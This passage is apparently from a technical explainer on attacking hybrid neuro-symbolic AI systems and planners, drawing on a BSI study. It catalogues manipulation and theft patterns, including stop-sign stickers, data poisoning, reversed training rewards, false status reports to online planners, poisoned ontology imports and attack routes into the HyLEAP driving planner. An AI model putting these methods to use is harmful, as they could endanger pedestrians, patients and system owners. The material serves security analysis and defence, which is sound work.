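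The six targets also do not include the translation between modules as a separate target. This translation is needed because a network typically outputs numbers and the S-module needs symbols. Müller and colleagues place it at the edge of the receiving module and do not draw it. Suppose a table in the car's software translates class 14 as "stop" and class 3 as "speed limit 45". An attacker who swaps the two entries does not change the network, its output or the traffic rules, but the rule-based program receives a false symbol. An analyst could record this as a manipulation of the S-module's input, but only after noticing that the table exists.

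### Sequential and entangled systems

A hybrid system is sequential (SEQ) if data flows between its modules in only one direction. The car is a sequential N→S system because the network passes a label to the rule-based program and receives nothing back. In an S→N system, the symbolic part supplies the network with input.

A system is entangled (ENT) if each module depends on the other's output. Müller and colleagues write such systems as N→S→N or S→N→S, depending on which module produces the system's main output. Data may loop between the modules many times.

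The same system can be entangled in training and sequential in operation. Müller and colleagues give the example of TAMER\*, a planner assisted by a neural network. In *Synthesis of Search Heuristics for Temporal Planning via Reinforcement Learning*, Micheli and Valentini (2020) motivate the work with the examples of a factory whose managers plan its logistics once a day and a drone that flies different missions over the same area. A conventional planner starts from nothing each time, and they wanted one that benefits from experience.

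The planner handles temporal planning, which Micheli and Valentini define as finding a course of actions that reaches a goal despite time constraints such as deadlines. The number of possible courses grows quickly with the size of the problem, so the planner needs a heuristic, a rule of thumb for deciding which possibilities to explore first. Micheli and Valentini (2021) obtained the heuristic by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards for good results. The program trained on a set of problems from one field of application and learned a value function, which estimates the reward it can expect. Micheli and Valentini then converted the value function into a heuristic and reported encouraging results in two case studies.

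Müller and colleagues describe a training process in which the planner serves as a simulator and gives the network feedback on its attempts. Each module affects the other, so the system has the form N→S→N during training. In operation, the trained network supplies the heuristic that the planner uses, and nothing flows back to change the network, so the form is N→S. An attacker who tampers with the planner can therefore corrupt the network during training but not during operation.

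The sequential label depends on treating the whole heuristic as a single output of the network. A search program ordinarily evaluates its heuristic at each state it considers, so at a finer level of detail the planner sends states to the network and receives values in return. Müller and colleagues classify another planner, HyLEAP, as entangled in operation because of such an exchange. An analyst who reads "sequential" in a catalogue should therefore check whether the later component also sends requests to the earlier one.

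Developers can also add connections between the neural and symbolic parts in later versions. In *Exploiting Symbolic Heuristics for the Synthesis of Domain-Specific Temporal Planning Guidance*, Brugnara, Valentini and Micheli (2025) use existing symbolic heuristics when they produce the learned guidance. Anyone who adapts an attack pattern to this version has to consider who can alter those heuristics, which was unnecessary if the earlier version learned without them.

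### The six patterns

Each of the six patterns has a three-letter abbreviation. The first letter stands for manipulation (M) or theft (T), the second for the hybrid system (H), and the third for the model (M), input (I) or output (O). The table below lists the targets in each module, with invented examples from the car.

| Pattern | N-module target | S-module target | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM: manipulation of the model | Weights, settings, stored data | Rules, ontology or planning model | Someone deletes the rule that a stop sign obliges the driver to halt |
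| MHI: manipulation of the input | Photographs and other data | Labels, facts, queries or planning problems | Someone puts a sticker on a sign |
| MHO: manipulation of the output | Label scores or estimates | Conclusions, decisions or plans | Someone replaces "halt" with "drive on" |
| THM: theft of the model | Weights, settings, stored data | Rules, ontology or planning model | A competitor copies the network |
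| THI: theft of the input | Photographs and other data | Labels, facts, queries or planning problems | Someone copies the training photographs |
| THO: theft of the output | Label scores or estimates | Conclusions, decisions or plans | Someone records every decision the car makes |

Each pattern comes in a sequential and an entangled variant, which Müller and colleagues mark with a suffix, as in MHM-SEQ and MHM-ENT. They add "|N" or "|S" to restrict a pattern to one module. MHM|S, for example, means manipulation of the symbolic model.

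The six hybrid patterns cover only manipulation and theft. They omit flooding, in which an attacker sends a planner so many requests that it stops responding, although Müller and colleagues describe this attack separately for symbolic planners. An analyst who works through the table could therefore overlook every attack on availability, even though Vassilev and colleagues treat disrupting availability as one of the attacker's main goals.

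### Direct and indirect manipulation

Because the modules are connected, an attacker can reach one through the other. Müller and colleagues call the manipulation of a module's model direct if the attacker changes that model or the module's own input. They call it indirect if the attacker changes the input, model or output of the other module and the effect carries over to the first. They also apply this distinction to the manipulation of outputs.

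"Direct" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. Adding mislabelled photographs to the training set counts as a direct manipulation of the N-module, even if the attacker never touches the network's weights, because the photographs are that module's own input.

In the car, an indirect manipulation of the S-module's output proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker puts a computed sticker on a stop sign, which changes the network's input.
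2. The network applies its unchanged weights and outputs "speed limit 45".
3. The rule-based program accepts the label as a fact. It applies its unchanged rules and concludes that the car need not halt.

The attack leaves both models intact, so inspecting the rules or comparing the weights with a backup copy would reveal nothing wrong. Müller and colleagues point out that an attacker can change the S-module's output in this way without changing its semantic model.

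In entangled systems, an attack on the symbolic part can also affect the neural part. Suppose an attacker gains access to a TAMER\*-like drone planner during training and alters its planning model so that a flight across a valley appears to take two minutes instead of ten. Simulated missions through the valley then meet their deadlines and earn rewards, so the network learns to give that route a high value. The attacker restores the correct flight time before the system goes into operation.

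The planning model now passes inspection, but the network has retained the error and still directs the search towards the valley. The planner should reject a plan that misses its deadline, because it checks plans against the corrected model, but it may spend so long on the hopeless route that it finds no plan in time. The attacker's direct change to the symbolic model has been removed, but the indirect change to the neural model remains.

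Nobody has reported this attack on TAMER\*. The example shows why a defender of an entangled system needs records from the training phase, since checking the finished planning model would be too late.

Müller and colleagues expect indirect attacks on the models of entangled systems to require the most detailed knowledge, because the attacker has to predict how one module will respond to altered feedback from the other. This applies to an attacker who wants a specific result, but one who only wants the drone planner to perform badly could enter false flight times without predicting anything.

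### Counting the candidates

An analyst can turn the scheme into a checklist by combining each of the two actions with each of the six targets in each of the two phases, which gives 24 candidates. Müller and colleagues assume that nobody can change or replace the trained network during operation, which removes one candidate and leaves 23. Their study does not give this total, which is calculated here from their scheme. The total counts places to look for attacks and does not measure how many attacks would work.

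The same arithmetic gives 11 candidates for a neural network alone (2 × 3 × 2 − 1) and 12 for a symbolic module alone. These total 23, so connecting the modules adds routes between them but no new candidates. For example, a sticker on a sign counts as one candidate, manipulation of the N-module's input during operation, whether or not a rule-based program receives the label. If a program does receive it, the sticker can also affect the decision to halt.

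Some of the 23 candidates may not apply to a particular system. If the car's rule-based program doesn't run while the network is being trained, the program has no input or output in that phase to manipulate or steal. That eliminates four candidates and leaves 19. Attacks on the rules stay on the list, because someone could alter or copy the rules before the car goes on sale.

The analyst should restore the excluded 24th candidate if the network can change after deployment, because the N-module's model is then a target during operation. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users while it was in service, and a manufacturer may send new weights to cars already on the road.

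### Familiar attacks in terms of the patterns

Security researchers usually speak of evasion, poisoning, theft and privacy attacks rather than MHI or THM. Müller and colleagues relate the two sets of terms. The middle column of the table gives their classification, and the right-hand column applies it to the car.

| Familiar attack | Pattern | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | MHO, during operation | A sticker alters the photograph (MHI), and the label and the decision come out wrong (MHO) |
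| Data poisoning | MHO, by way of the training phase | Mislabelled photographs (MHI) alter the weights (MHM), and later decisions come out wrong (MHO) |
| Model theft | THM and THI | The attacker copies the weights, or trains a substitute on inputs and the answers to them |
| Privacy attack | THM and THI | The attacker uses a stolen or substitute model to learn about the training photographs |

Müller and colleagues classify both evasion and data poisoning under MHO because their final effect is an output that the developer did not intend. But a defender against poisoning has to protect the training data and examine the resulting model, which are the concerns of MHI and MHM. Someone who read only the catalogue's MHO entry on poisoning would find advice about the end of the attack. Writing out the whole chain, as in the right-hand column, avoids this problem.

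Privacy attacks fit the two-phase scheme awkwardly. In the example of the cancer centre's risk calculator, the patient's record was used in training, but the attacker extracts the information during operation by sending queries. An analyst who assigns each attack to one phase has to decide whether the phase refers to the target or to the attacker's action.

The translation is also difficult for symbolic planners. An evasion attack, by definition, changes a system's input but not its model, and Müller and colleagues state that this is impossible for a planner. They reason that the input, a description of the available actions and the problem to solve, becomes part of the planning model, so any change to the input also changes the model.

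This follows from how they draw the boundary between input and model, and it doesn't protect the planner. Someone who gives the planner a false description can still obtain a harmful plan, but the attack counts as MHM instead of evasion. By contrast, Müller and colleagues note that symbolic modules that engineers have trained and then left unchanged remain open to evasion if the attacker presents rare inputs that the developer did not test.

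### More points of attack, and more skill to use them

Müller and colleagues claim that a hybrid system exposes more points of attack than a conventional AI system, but that a targeted attack on a hybrid usually requires more skill. They cautiously answer the BSI's question by judging hybrids, on balance, "potentially more or at least not less resilient" than neural networks alone.

They argue that hybrid systems have more attack points because these systems have more components and connections. An attacker can target the weakest component, and its connections can spread the effect to the rest of the system. The count above is consistent with this, with 23 candidates for a hybrid system and 11 for a neural network, but a larger number of candidates does not necessarily mean greater risk. A rule set that nobody outside the company can reach adds six candidates to the count in each phase but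 may add very little danger.

The claim about skill rests on what an attacker has to know. An evasion attack on a neural network requires the network or a good substitute. Müller and colleagues argue that attacking a hybrid system also requires understanding the S-module, how data flows between the modules, and how the S-module uses the network's results. In their description of an attack with complete knowledge of a sequential system, the attacker steals the model, inputs and outputs of both modules, then simulates the system and tries out altered inputs on the copy. An entangled system is even harder to simulate without its program code.

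Attackers usually compute a sticker by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would alter the network's scores. Many symbolic methods have no gradient, because a rule either applies or does not. Attackers without access to the network can sometimes estimate the gradient by sending slightly different images and comparing the scores. If the system returns only a conclusion such as "halt", small changes have no visible effect until the conclusion flips. Attackers can still search for that flip, but Müller and colleagues point out that queries take time and money.

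They allow several exceptions. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can proceed by trial and error. Developers in some fields rely on a few standard models, so an attacker may be able to guess what the system contains. An evasion attack can also succeed without all six thefts, since partial knowledge may be enough.

The car example suggests a broader exception. An attacker who wants the car to drive through a junction needs to know only that the rule-based program acts on the label. The attacker can compute a sticker that produces the label "speed limit 45" exactly as for the recogniser alone. The missing gradient and the details of the rules do not matter, because the attacker can target the label, whose meaning anyone can understand. If the program compares labels with a map, the attacker also has to learn about the map and find a way around it, which makes the claim about skill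 more convincing.

In TAMER\*, the network outputs an estimate that guides a search. To produce a particular bad plan, an attacker would have to work out which estimates lead the search to it, which is probably much harder than choosing a false label. The extra skill needed to attack a hybrid system therefore seems to depend on how easily the attacker can interpret what passes between the modules, and on whether the S-module checks it.

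Müller and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed to attack HyLEAP might count as a built-in defence, but this defence would be fragile. A former employee may already have the knowledge, and a single break-in could yield the models and data of both modules if the developer stores them together. Once someone has published a tool for an attack, later attackers may need little understanding of either module.

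Neither claim is supported by a measurement of attackers' effort. Müller and colleagues propose building an experimental system and systematically attacking both of its modules. Researchers could test the claim about skill by giving attackers the same goal against a neural network alone and against a hybrid system that contains it, then comparing the number of queries, the information needed and the success rate.

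## Adapting patterns to symbolic planners and reasoners

An attacker can change the descriptions a symbolic planner plans from, the reports it receives or the plan it produces, even though the planner has no neural network to attack or training data to poison. Müller and colleagues wrote attack patterns for offline and online planners. An offline planner finishes its plan before the controller, the program that operates the robot or machine, starts to carry it out. An online planner receives reports from the controller while still planning.

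### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels between a depot, a workshop and an office. Its planner involves four things that an attacker might want to read or change:

- The **domain model** defines which facts can hold and which actions the robot can take.
- The **problem model** describes the current situation and the goal.
- The **internal model** is everything the planner uses or builds during its search, including its copies of the other two models and its unfinished plans.
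- The **plan** is the sequence of actions that goes to the controller.

Engineers usually write the domain and problem models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. For each action, they state what must hold beforehand and what changes afterwards. The robot has four actions:

| Action | What must hold beforehand | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The robot and the parcel are at the same place; the lid is unlocked | The parcel is in the robot |
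| Lock | The lid is unlocked | The lid is locked |
| Drive | The robot is at the starting place; the lid is locked | The robot is at the destination |
| Unload | The parcel is in the robot | The parcel is where the robot is; the lid is unlocked |

In the problem model, the robot and one parcel are at the depot, the lid is unlocked, and the goal is to have the parcel at the office. With three places and one parcel, the four actions have 13 concrete versions, such as "drive from the depot to the office". The planner searches for a sequence of these that reaches the goal. The shortest has four steps: load, lock, drive to the office, and unload.

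Now an attacker deletes from the domain model the requirement that the lid is locked before the robot drives. A planner that minimises the number of steps drops the locking step, and the robot carries the parcel across the building in an unlocked box. The planner's program and goal are unchanged. VAL, a tool that checks plans against PDDL models, would accept the new plan because every step satisfies the altered model. D-VAL, which compares two domain models, could reveal the deletion if the engineers had kept a trustworthy copy of the original.

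An attacker can also force an extra action into the plan. Müller and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a new action and changes the initial situation and the goal so that every solution needs it. For the robot, the attacker could add an "inspect parcel" action that is possible only at the workshop, and add an inspection stamp to the goal. Every delivery would then pass through the workshop, where an accomplice could open the box or the owner could charge a fee.

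### Attacks and their targets

Müller and colleagues list four attacks on planners and match each to its possible targets:

| Attack | Targets in an offline planner | Targets in an online planner |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Domain model, problem model, internal model, plan | The same four |
| Model manipulation | Domain model, problem model, plan | The same three, plus the internal model and the planner itself |
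| Output manipulation | Plan | Plan |
| Flooding | Planner | Planner |

They assume that outsiders can at most read an offline planner's internal model once planning has ended, so an attacker can steal the model but not change it. They list the plan under both kinds of manipulation, apparently because it is part of the internal model until the planner outputs it.

A thief who copies the robot's plans and problem models learns who receives parcels and when. Past plans can also help the thief predict future goals. The thief can use the stolen models to prepare other attacks, since an attacker has to know how a planner's models are written to change them convincingly.

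In output manipulation, the attacker intercepts the plan on its way to the controller and alters it. Müller and colleagues recommend that the controller validate the plan and that a person check it for unwanted actions. Validation would catch a plan that leaves the parcel at the workshop, because that plan misses the goal, but not one that takes a needless detour through the workshop on the way to the office. Harmful steps can also pass validation as long as the plan still works. *PROTEA* (2026) presents a dataset of household robot plans with such steps inserted, including fire hazards and food contamination, and a checker that uses a language model to judge whether a plan is safe.

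The recommended defences against flooding a planner with requests are authentication and a list of permitted senders. Neither helps much if a permitted sender submits a few very hard problems, because searching for a plan can take a lot of computing time.

### False reports during planning

An online planner has to accept new information. XPlan2, one of the planners in the BSI study, updates its internal model when the controller reports that a fact or the goal has changed, or that an action has become available or unavailable. It then checks whether the change affects the current plan and, if necessary, replans from a suitable point.

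According to Müller and colleagues, online planners usually neither authenticate such reports nor check whether they make sense. An attacker could therefore send the delivery robot's planner a false report that the direct route to the office is closed. The planner would remove that drive from its internal model and send the robot through the workshop. The domain and problem files in storage would remain correct, so an engineer who inspected them later would find nothing wrong. The internal model and the planner itself become targets because an attacker can use the planner's own update process to change the model and steer replanning.

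Müller and colleagues give the example of a version of XPlan2 that plans the transport of patients back to their home countries. It has to react to changes in flights, destinations and the patient's condition, and a false report about any of these could endanger the patient.

The BSI study is inconsistent about what this attack requires. The attack pattern lists read access to the full internal model as a prerequisite, but the summary of the same chapter says that an attacker who intercepts the feedback needs no access to the planner or its model. The two statements probably apply to attackers with different goals. An attacker who wants a particular plan benefits from seeing the unfinished plan and timing the report to fit it, while one who only wants to cause a detour needs to know little more than the report format.

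Robots that plan with language models have the same weakness. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) lists altered status and error messages among the threats to these robots. Such messages put the planning loop out of sync with the robot's real state.

### Experiments with missing actions

Security researchers have used planners to study attacks more than they have studied attacks on planners, as Müller and colleagues noted in 2022. *CVE2AP* (2026) still describes PDDL as a widely adopted way to model multi-step cyber attacks. However, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Planning*, directly tested how little an attacker has to change. They attacked two widely used planning programs by removing a few concrete actions from the set available.

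Removing "drive from the depot to the office" lengthens the robot's plan from four steps to five, because the robot has to go through the workshop. Removing "unload at the office" leaves no plan. In a task with thousands of actions, finding the few most damaging removals is computationally hard. Vie and colleagues therefore solved many small tasks, removed each action of the solution in turn, and stored the pattern of steps around the most damaging removal. They then looked for the same patterns in larger tasks.

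The tests on Fast Downward, an offline planner, used tasks from a planning competition. In six of the seven areas tested, removing up to four actions raised the plan's cost or made the task unsolvable in 70.59% to 100% of tasks. Removing two actions made every task based on ground traffic at Munich Airport unsolvable. For the seventh area, data processing across a network, the paper gives a success rate of 41.67% in one place and 58.32% in another. These add up to 99.99%, so one may be the failure rate. The percentages also suggest samples of no more than about 20 tasks per area.

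The network tasks held up better because they divide into independent parts. If an attacker blocks one part, the planner has to replan only that part.

The other program, D\* Lite, finds paths and adapts to obstacles as it goes. The attacker added walls to a maze while the program's agent moved through it. An attacker who knew the agent's next move and its search heuristic succeeded in 66.86% of cases with one wall and 82.65% with two. An attacker who knew neither succeeded in 60.41% with one wall and 82.75% with two. The average detour from a single wall was only about two and a half steps for both attackers.

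Müller and colleagues expect an attacker to need detailed knowledge of a symbolic method's special structures, but these results suggest that knowledge of the algorithm matters little and that knowledge of the task matters more. Even the least informed attacker in the experiments by Vie and colleagues knew the goal and the starting point or current position.

The experiments on Fast Downward don't cover how an attacker would remove an action, because the researchers removed it inside the program. In practice, an attacker would have to block a runway, alter a stock database or send false hazard messages to a car. Vie and colleagues mention the artist Simon Weckert, who walked down an almost empty street with 99 phones. Mapping software registered the phones as a traffic jam and routed drivers elsewhere.

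### Whether anyone can evade a planner

Müller and colleagues rule out evasion attacks on planners because they count a planner's input, the domain and problem models, as part of its internal model. Yet they treat a photograph given to a neural network as input, not as part of the network's model. If they counted the numbers that the network computes from the photograph as part of its model, they would have to rule out evasion attacks on networks too, and putting stickers on a stop sign to fool the network would be model manipulation.

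They also classify attacks differently for another symbolic method, the Bayesian network, which calculates how likely an event is given earlier ones. In their example, a bank uses one to detect credit card fraud. A thief with a stolen card number books and cancels flights before renting a car, so that the rental looks like part of a trip. Müller and colleagues call this a classic evasion attack. Yet a Bayesian network updates its probabilities after every observation, so the bookings change its stored information much as a new fact changes a planner's.

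Other researchers place the boundary elsewhere. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) tests a planner with a learned world model that receives its goal as a picture. Changing the goal picture by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 cut the planner's success rate from 87.0% to 32.3%. The attack left the learned model unchanged, so it is evasion in the usual sense, but by the argument above it would be manipulation of the problem model. For similar systems, *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the perceived starting situation from attacks on the predicted effects of actions, which roughly matches the division between problem and domain model.

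Planners still differ from neural networks in how they fail. A network that reads a stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign has misread its input. A planner that works correctly returns a plan that solves the problem it was given, so a harmful plan usually means that the problem description was wrong or incomplete.

But a plan can reach the goal and still be poor. In experiments by Vie and colleagues, removing six actions from the network tasks lowered the average plan cost, which means Fast Downward had previously missed better solutions. An attacker could look for accurate, ordinary-looking problems on which the search performs badly.

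Planners can also make bad decisions from accurate information about the world. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) tested three open-source planning programs for self-driving cars against an attacker who could only place harmless-looking objects, such as cardboard boxes, near the road. It found nine flaws that could make a car stop unnecessarily or otherwise fail to complete its journey. Because the boxes are real and off the road, the attack can work even when the planner receives a correct description of them.

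Evading a planner is therefore impossible mostly by definition, and the definitions can mislead a defender. A defender who classifies the cardboard-box attack as model manipulation will find advice about access control and authentication. Neither would help, because the attacker never touches the planner's files and the report of a box is genuine. The remedy is to correct how the planner responds to boxes beside the road.

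An analyst can avoid the dispute by recording both where an attack enters and where it takes effect. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) does this for robots. If an attacker edits a goal or plan directly, the attack enters at the planning stage. If the plan changes only because of an attack on a sensor or an instruction, the attack spreads or takes effect at the planning stage.

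### Contradictions in an ontology

Engineers often build a domain model partly from ontologies that others have written. Müller and colleagues describe an attacker who offers a manipulated ontology for import. The ontology may contradict itself, or it may be consistent on its own but contradict the ontologies it is combined with.

Suppose the robot's own ontology has the rule that every medicine parcel is restricted. An attacker supplies an ontology of parcel types in which every medicine parcel is unrestricted and nothing is both restricted and unrestricted. Each ontology is consistent by itself. Once they are merged, any medicine parcel would have to be both restricted and unrestricted, which is a contradiction, but this causes no trouble until the system records a medicine parcel.

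Then parcel 17 arrives, and it contains medicine. The system can now prove that parcel 17 is restricted and that it is not. From these two statements, it can prove anything, for example that the robot is at the office:

1. Parcel 17 is restricted. Therefore, parcel 17 is restricted or the robot is at the office.
2. Parcel 17 is not restricted. Therefore, the robot is at the office.

The same steps work for any other statement, including "the robot is not at the office". This is why Müller and colleagues say that every question to an inconsistent ontology gets a positive answer. A reasoner that checks for consistency first could report the inconsistency instead, and the attack would then only put the system out of service.

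The delay makes the cause hard to find. The last change before the failure was a true record of an ordinary parcel, but the harmful import may have happened months earlier. *A New Method for the Semantic Integration of Multiple OWL Ontologies* (2018) describes this situation in general terms. An ontology with a class that can have no members is still consistent, so people can publish and use it, but it becomes inconsistent when someone adds a member to that class. According to the paper, existing reasoners could detect both conditions but did not diagnose them or offer a solution.

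Another operation, called forgetting, reduces a merged ontology to the terms needed for a particular set of questions and preserves everything that follows about those terms. If the questions concern only the robot's location, the rules about medicine disappear. The contradiction remains, because every statement about the location still follows, but the rules that caused it can no longer be inspected. Müller and colleagues say that a contradiction discovered at this stage can hardly be corrected.

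One possible remedy is to reason with only part of the ontology. *An Embedding-based Approach to Inconsistency-tolerant Reasoning with Inconsistent Ontologies* (2023) uses the largest subsets that contain no contradiction. In the example, dropping any one of the three rules would remove the contradiction. Logic alone does not show which rule came from the attacker, so the system might drop a true one. Müller and colleagues also think tolerating contradictions would make attacks harder to detect.

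Consistency checks cannot catch a false statement that fits with everything else. If an import adds that the workshop is a secure storage area, this contradicts nothing, and the robot may leave parcels there. Such statements can also enter from public sources. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) points out that security systems often take in new threat reports from open sources, which lets an attacker insert misinformation.

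Müller and colleagues report no experiments on these ontology attacks. They recommend importing only from trusted sources and checking consistency before and after a merger, but add that tools for doing this automatically are rare in practical applications.

### Readable models help both sides

The attacks on the robot and its ontology are easy to follow because people can read the models. Müller and colleagues see this readability as a trade-off. An attacker with access to the model can work out what to change without lengthy experiments, but a defender can also read it, check it for contradictions and test it formally, which is much harder with millions of network weights. The researchers expect a manipulation to be harder to notice if it has no effect in normal use and is only indirectly connected to the intended harm.

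An engineer who has a copy of the original can find the deleted lid condition in seconds. Without a copy, the engineer has to notice that a line is missing, which is hard because the remaining text is correct PDDL.

Readable rules and tasks can also become hard to inspect once a program translates them. Müller and colleagues note that some reasoners translate their rules into long logical formulas that lose the original structure, which makes a manipulation very hard to see. Fast Downward likewise translates a task before searching for a plan. Vie and colleagues removed actions during that translation, so anyone who checked the PDDL files would have found them intact.

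Müller and colleagues consider the effort of writing correct PDDL an obstacle for attackers. That obstacle may be shrinking, since language models can help with the writing. *CVE2AP* uses them to generate PDDL descriptions of attacks from software vulnerability reports, but describes the task as challenging because the results have to satisfy formal planning constraints.

Müller and colleagues called for experiments on the trade-off. The nearest evidence comes from robots that use language models. In tests for *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026), attackers who received feedback on a safety system's internal decisions did better against every existing system tested, and one system's exposed rules showed them which hazards it did not cover. The attackers also saw verdicts and other information, so the tests do not isolate the effect of readable rules.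 The tests also measure only the attacker's side of the trade-off, because nobody used the rules to find and close the gaps first.

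## Adapting patterns to a neuro-symbolic planner

HyLEAP is a program that drives a simulated car past pedestrians. A planner works out what the car could do next, and a neural network estimates how well each possibility would turn out. Pusse and Klusch introduced it in 2019 in *Hybrid Online POMDP Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safer Self-Driving Cars*. Klusch later co-wrote the BSI study, which uses HyLEAP as its main example of a planner with a neural part. The planner and the network exchange data many times before every action, so an attacker who changes one can also affect the other.

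### Planning with hidden information

The delivery robot's planner had a full description of its surroundings. A car can detect where a pedestrian is standing but not where she intends to go. A planning problem with hidden information like this is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Planners for these problems work with a *belief*, which *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) defines as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the belief might assign 70% to waiting and 30% to crossing. When she steps towards the road, the planner raises the probability of crossing.

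In HyLEAP's version, the car receives the exact position of every visible pedestrian within 50 metres. At each step it chooses a steering angle and either keeps its speed or changes it by 5 km/h in either direction. It gains 1,000 points for reaching the destination, loses 1,000 for hitting someone and loses 500 for a near miss. Small deductions discourage delay and jerky driving. Each step further into the future reduces the weight of a reward or penalty by 2%.

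To choose an action, the planner builds a belief tree. The root is the current belief, and each branch is an action followed by something the car might observe. With three actions and ten possible observations, there are 30 beliefs after one step and 810,000 after four. DESPOT, the planning method of Ye and colleagues, keeps the tree small by sampling a limited number of possible futures, sometimes as few as 500, and ignoring observations that occur in none of them. Pusse and Klusch chose a variant that deliberately samples unlikely disasters such as crashes, which ordinary sampling tends to miss.

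Even this smaller tree is too large to follow every branch to the end of the journey, so the planner keeps two numbers for each belief. The lower bound is the least reward the car should be able to get from there, and the upper bound is the most it could hope for. *HyP-DESPOT* (2018) summarises the search as a loop:

1. Start at the root and follow the branches that look most promising according to the bounds.
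2. At the end of the path, add the next possible actions and observations, and give each new belief initial bounds.
3. Carry the new bounds back up to the root.

The planner repeats this until the two bounds at the root nearly meet or time runs out. HyLEAP then has the car take the action with the highest lower bound. The upper bounds largely determine which actions the planner examines during the search. The initial lower bounds come from a hand-written rule about possible collisions, and the initial upper bounds come from the network.

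### What the planner and the network exchange

During operation, HyLEAP repeats the following steps:

1. The driving simulator reports the car's state, the positions of visible pedestrians and a map that marks the road, the pavement and obstacles.
2. A separate path planner chooses the steering angle.
3. The main planner updates its belief and starts a tree.
4. For each new belief in the tree, the planner sends the network a small picture of the car's surroundings, with the car's past and intended path drawn in.
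5. The network returns an estimated value, which the planner adopts as the upper bound.
6. After many such exchanges, the planner outputs the change of speed, discards the tree and starts again with the next observation.

The network never receives a picture of the scene straight from the simulator. It receives only the situations that the planner is considering.

Training also connects the network and the planner. During a training scene, the network's weights stay fixed and the planner controls the car. Afterwards, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the value the network predicted and the reward the car collected, and the gap between the network's choice of actions and the planner's. The network thus learns from the planner's decisions, and its estimates then influence the planner's decisions in the next scene. Pusse and Klusch repeated this for 40,000 scenes over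 seven days. Müller and colleagues classify HyLEAP as entangled in both training and operation.

Pusse and Klusch tested HyLEAP on simulated accidents based on a large study of German road accidents. HyLEAP crashed in 3.01% of the test scenes, compared with 2.95% for the planner alone and 3.88% for a comparable network alone. HyLEAP was the safest of the three in five of the nine accident types, and the planner alone was the safest in three. Nobody had yet used HyLEAP in a real car when Müller and colleagues wrote in 2022.

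### Four routes into the model

Müller and colleagues adapt the generic pattern for model manipulation (MHM-ENT) to HyLEAP by listing four routes, a direct and an indirect one for each of HyLEAP's two parts.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| The network, directly | Weights, settings or stored experience; the rewards that the simulator sends | Training |
| The network, through the planner | The situations the planner sends, or the planner's decisions that the network learns from | Training |
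| The planner, directly | The belief tree, the steering path or the initial bounds; the positions that the simulator reports | Training and operation |
| The planner, through the network | The value estimates that the planner adopts as upper bounds | Training and operation |

Tampering with rewards is the simplest way to corrupt the network directly. In one example from Müller and colleagues, an attacker intercepts the simulator's signals and reverses them, so that the network earns points for crashing instead of for avoiding crashes. A cruder attack is to replace the whole network at the end of training.

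An attacker can corrupt the network through the planner by deleting pedestrians' positions from the planner's input during training. The planner then drives as if the street were empty, and the network learns to evaluate scenes other than the dangerous ones its developers meant it to practise on. The attack doesn't change the rewards or the training program, so a defender who inspected only the network's side would miss the cause.

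The catalogue's direct route into the planner covers changes that last for very different lengths of time. The planner discards its tree after every step, so an attacker who edits the tree has to do it again about every 0.3 seconds, based on HyLEAP's published running time. An edit to the rule for the lower bounds lasts until somebody finds it. A defender would look for tree edits in the running program and for rule edits in the stored files.

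In the last route, false estimates mislead the planner without any change to its files. Müller and colleagues expect these estimates to misguide the tree's construction and lead to worse actions.

The BSI study and the original paper describe the network's reward input differently. According to Müller and colleagues, the network receives no rewards from the environment during operation, but Pusse and Klusch list the last reward among its inputs. If the network still uses that input after training, an attacker could influence its estimates during operation by falsifying the reward. A real car has no simulator to supply rewards, so an engineer would have to add a component that computes them, and attackers could target that component too.

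### Inputs, outputs and theft

The other generic patterns follow from the same data flow. The table fills in HyLEAP's own data for each.

| Pattern | Data in HyLEAP | What the attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation (MHI-ENT) | Pedestrian positions and the map; in training, also the rewards | A wrong belief, or a badly trained network |
| Output manipulation (MHO-ENT) | The steering and speed command on its way to the car | Direct control for as long as the interception lasts |
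| Model theft (THM-ENT) | The network's weights, the rules for the bounds, the current tree | A copy on which to prepare other attacks |
| Input theft (THI-ENT) | Traffic scenes, and the pictures the planner sends to the network | Material for training a substitute network |
| Output theft (THO-ENT) | The car's actions and the network's estimates | The answers that belong to the stolen inputs |

The most valuable data to steal probably passes between the planner and the network. An attacker who records the planner's pictures and the network's replies has the data needed to train a substitute for the network. Watching the car drive reveals only one action per step, so an attacker limited to that has to guess at the thousands of estimates behind each action.

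The internal link also affects evasion, where an attacker tries to fool the network during operation. The planner draws the network's input pictures, so the attacker cannot simply supply a doctored one. Müller and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs detailed knowledge of how the planner produces the pictures. They discuss attackers who intercept data or misuse the system's interface. A pedestrian can do neither, but could still influence the pictures by moving, because the planner builds them from pedestrians' actual positions.

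The tests by Pusse and Klusch suggest what such a pedestrian might do. HyLEAP was indecisive in some scenes with people who walked slower than half a metre per second and crossed 10 to 20 metres ahead of the car. The planner alone could not keep up with people who zigzagged quickly. Anyone who has read the paper could exploit these accidental weaknesses by walking the same way on purpose.

### A corrupted estimate in numbers

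Müller and colleagues claim that the planner limits the damage a corrupted network can do. They accept that the car may drive less safely if an attacker has trained the network to value crashes, but claim that it will still drive at least as safely as it would with the planner alone, because an unchanged rule still sets the lower bound. Their one exception is an attacker who also changes the lower bound and the default policy, the simple way of driving that the planner assumes at the ends of the tree.

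We can test this claim with an invented example. A pedestrian stands at the kerb, and the car can accelerate, keep its speed or brake. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that examining an action more closely once reveals its true value.

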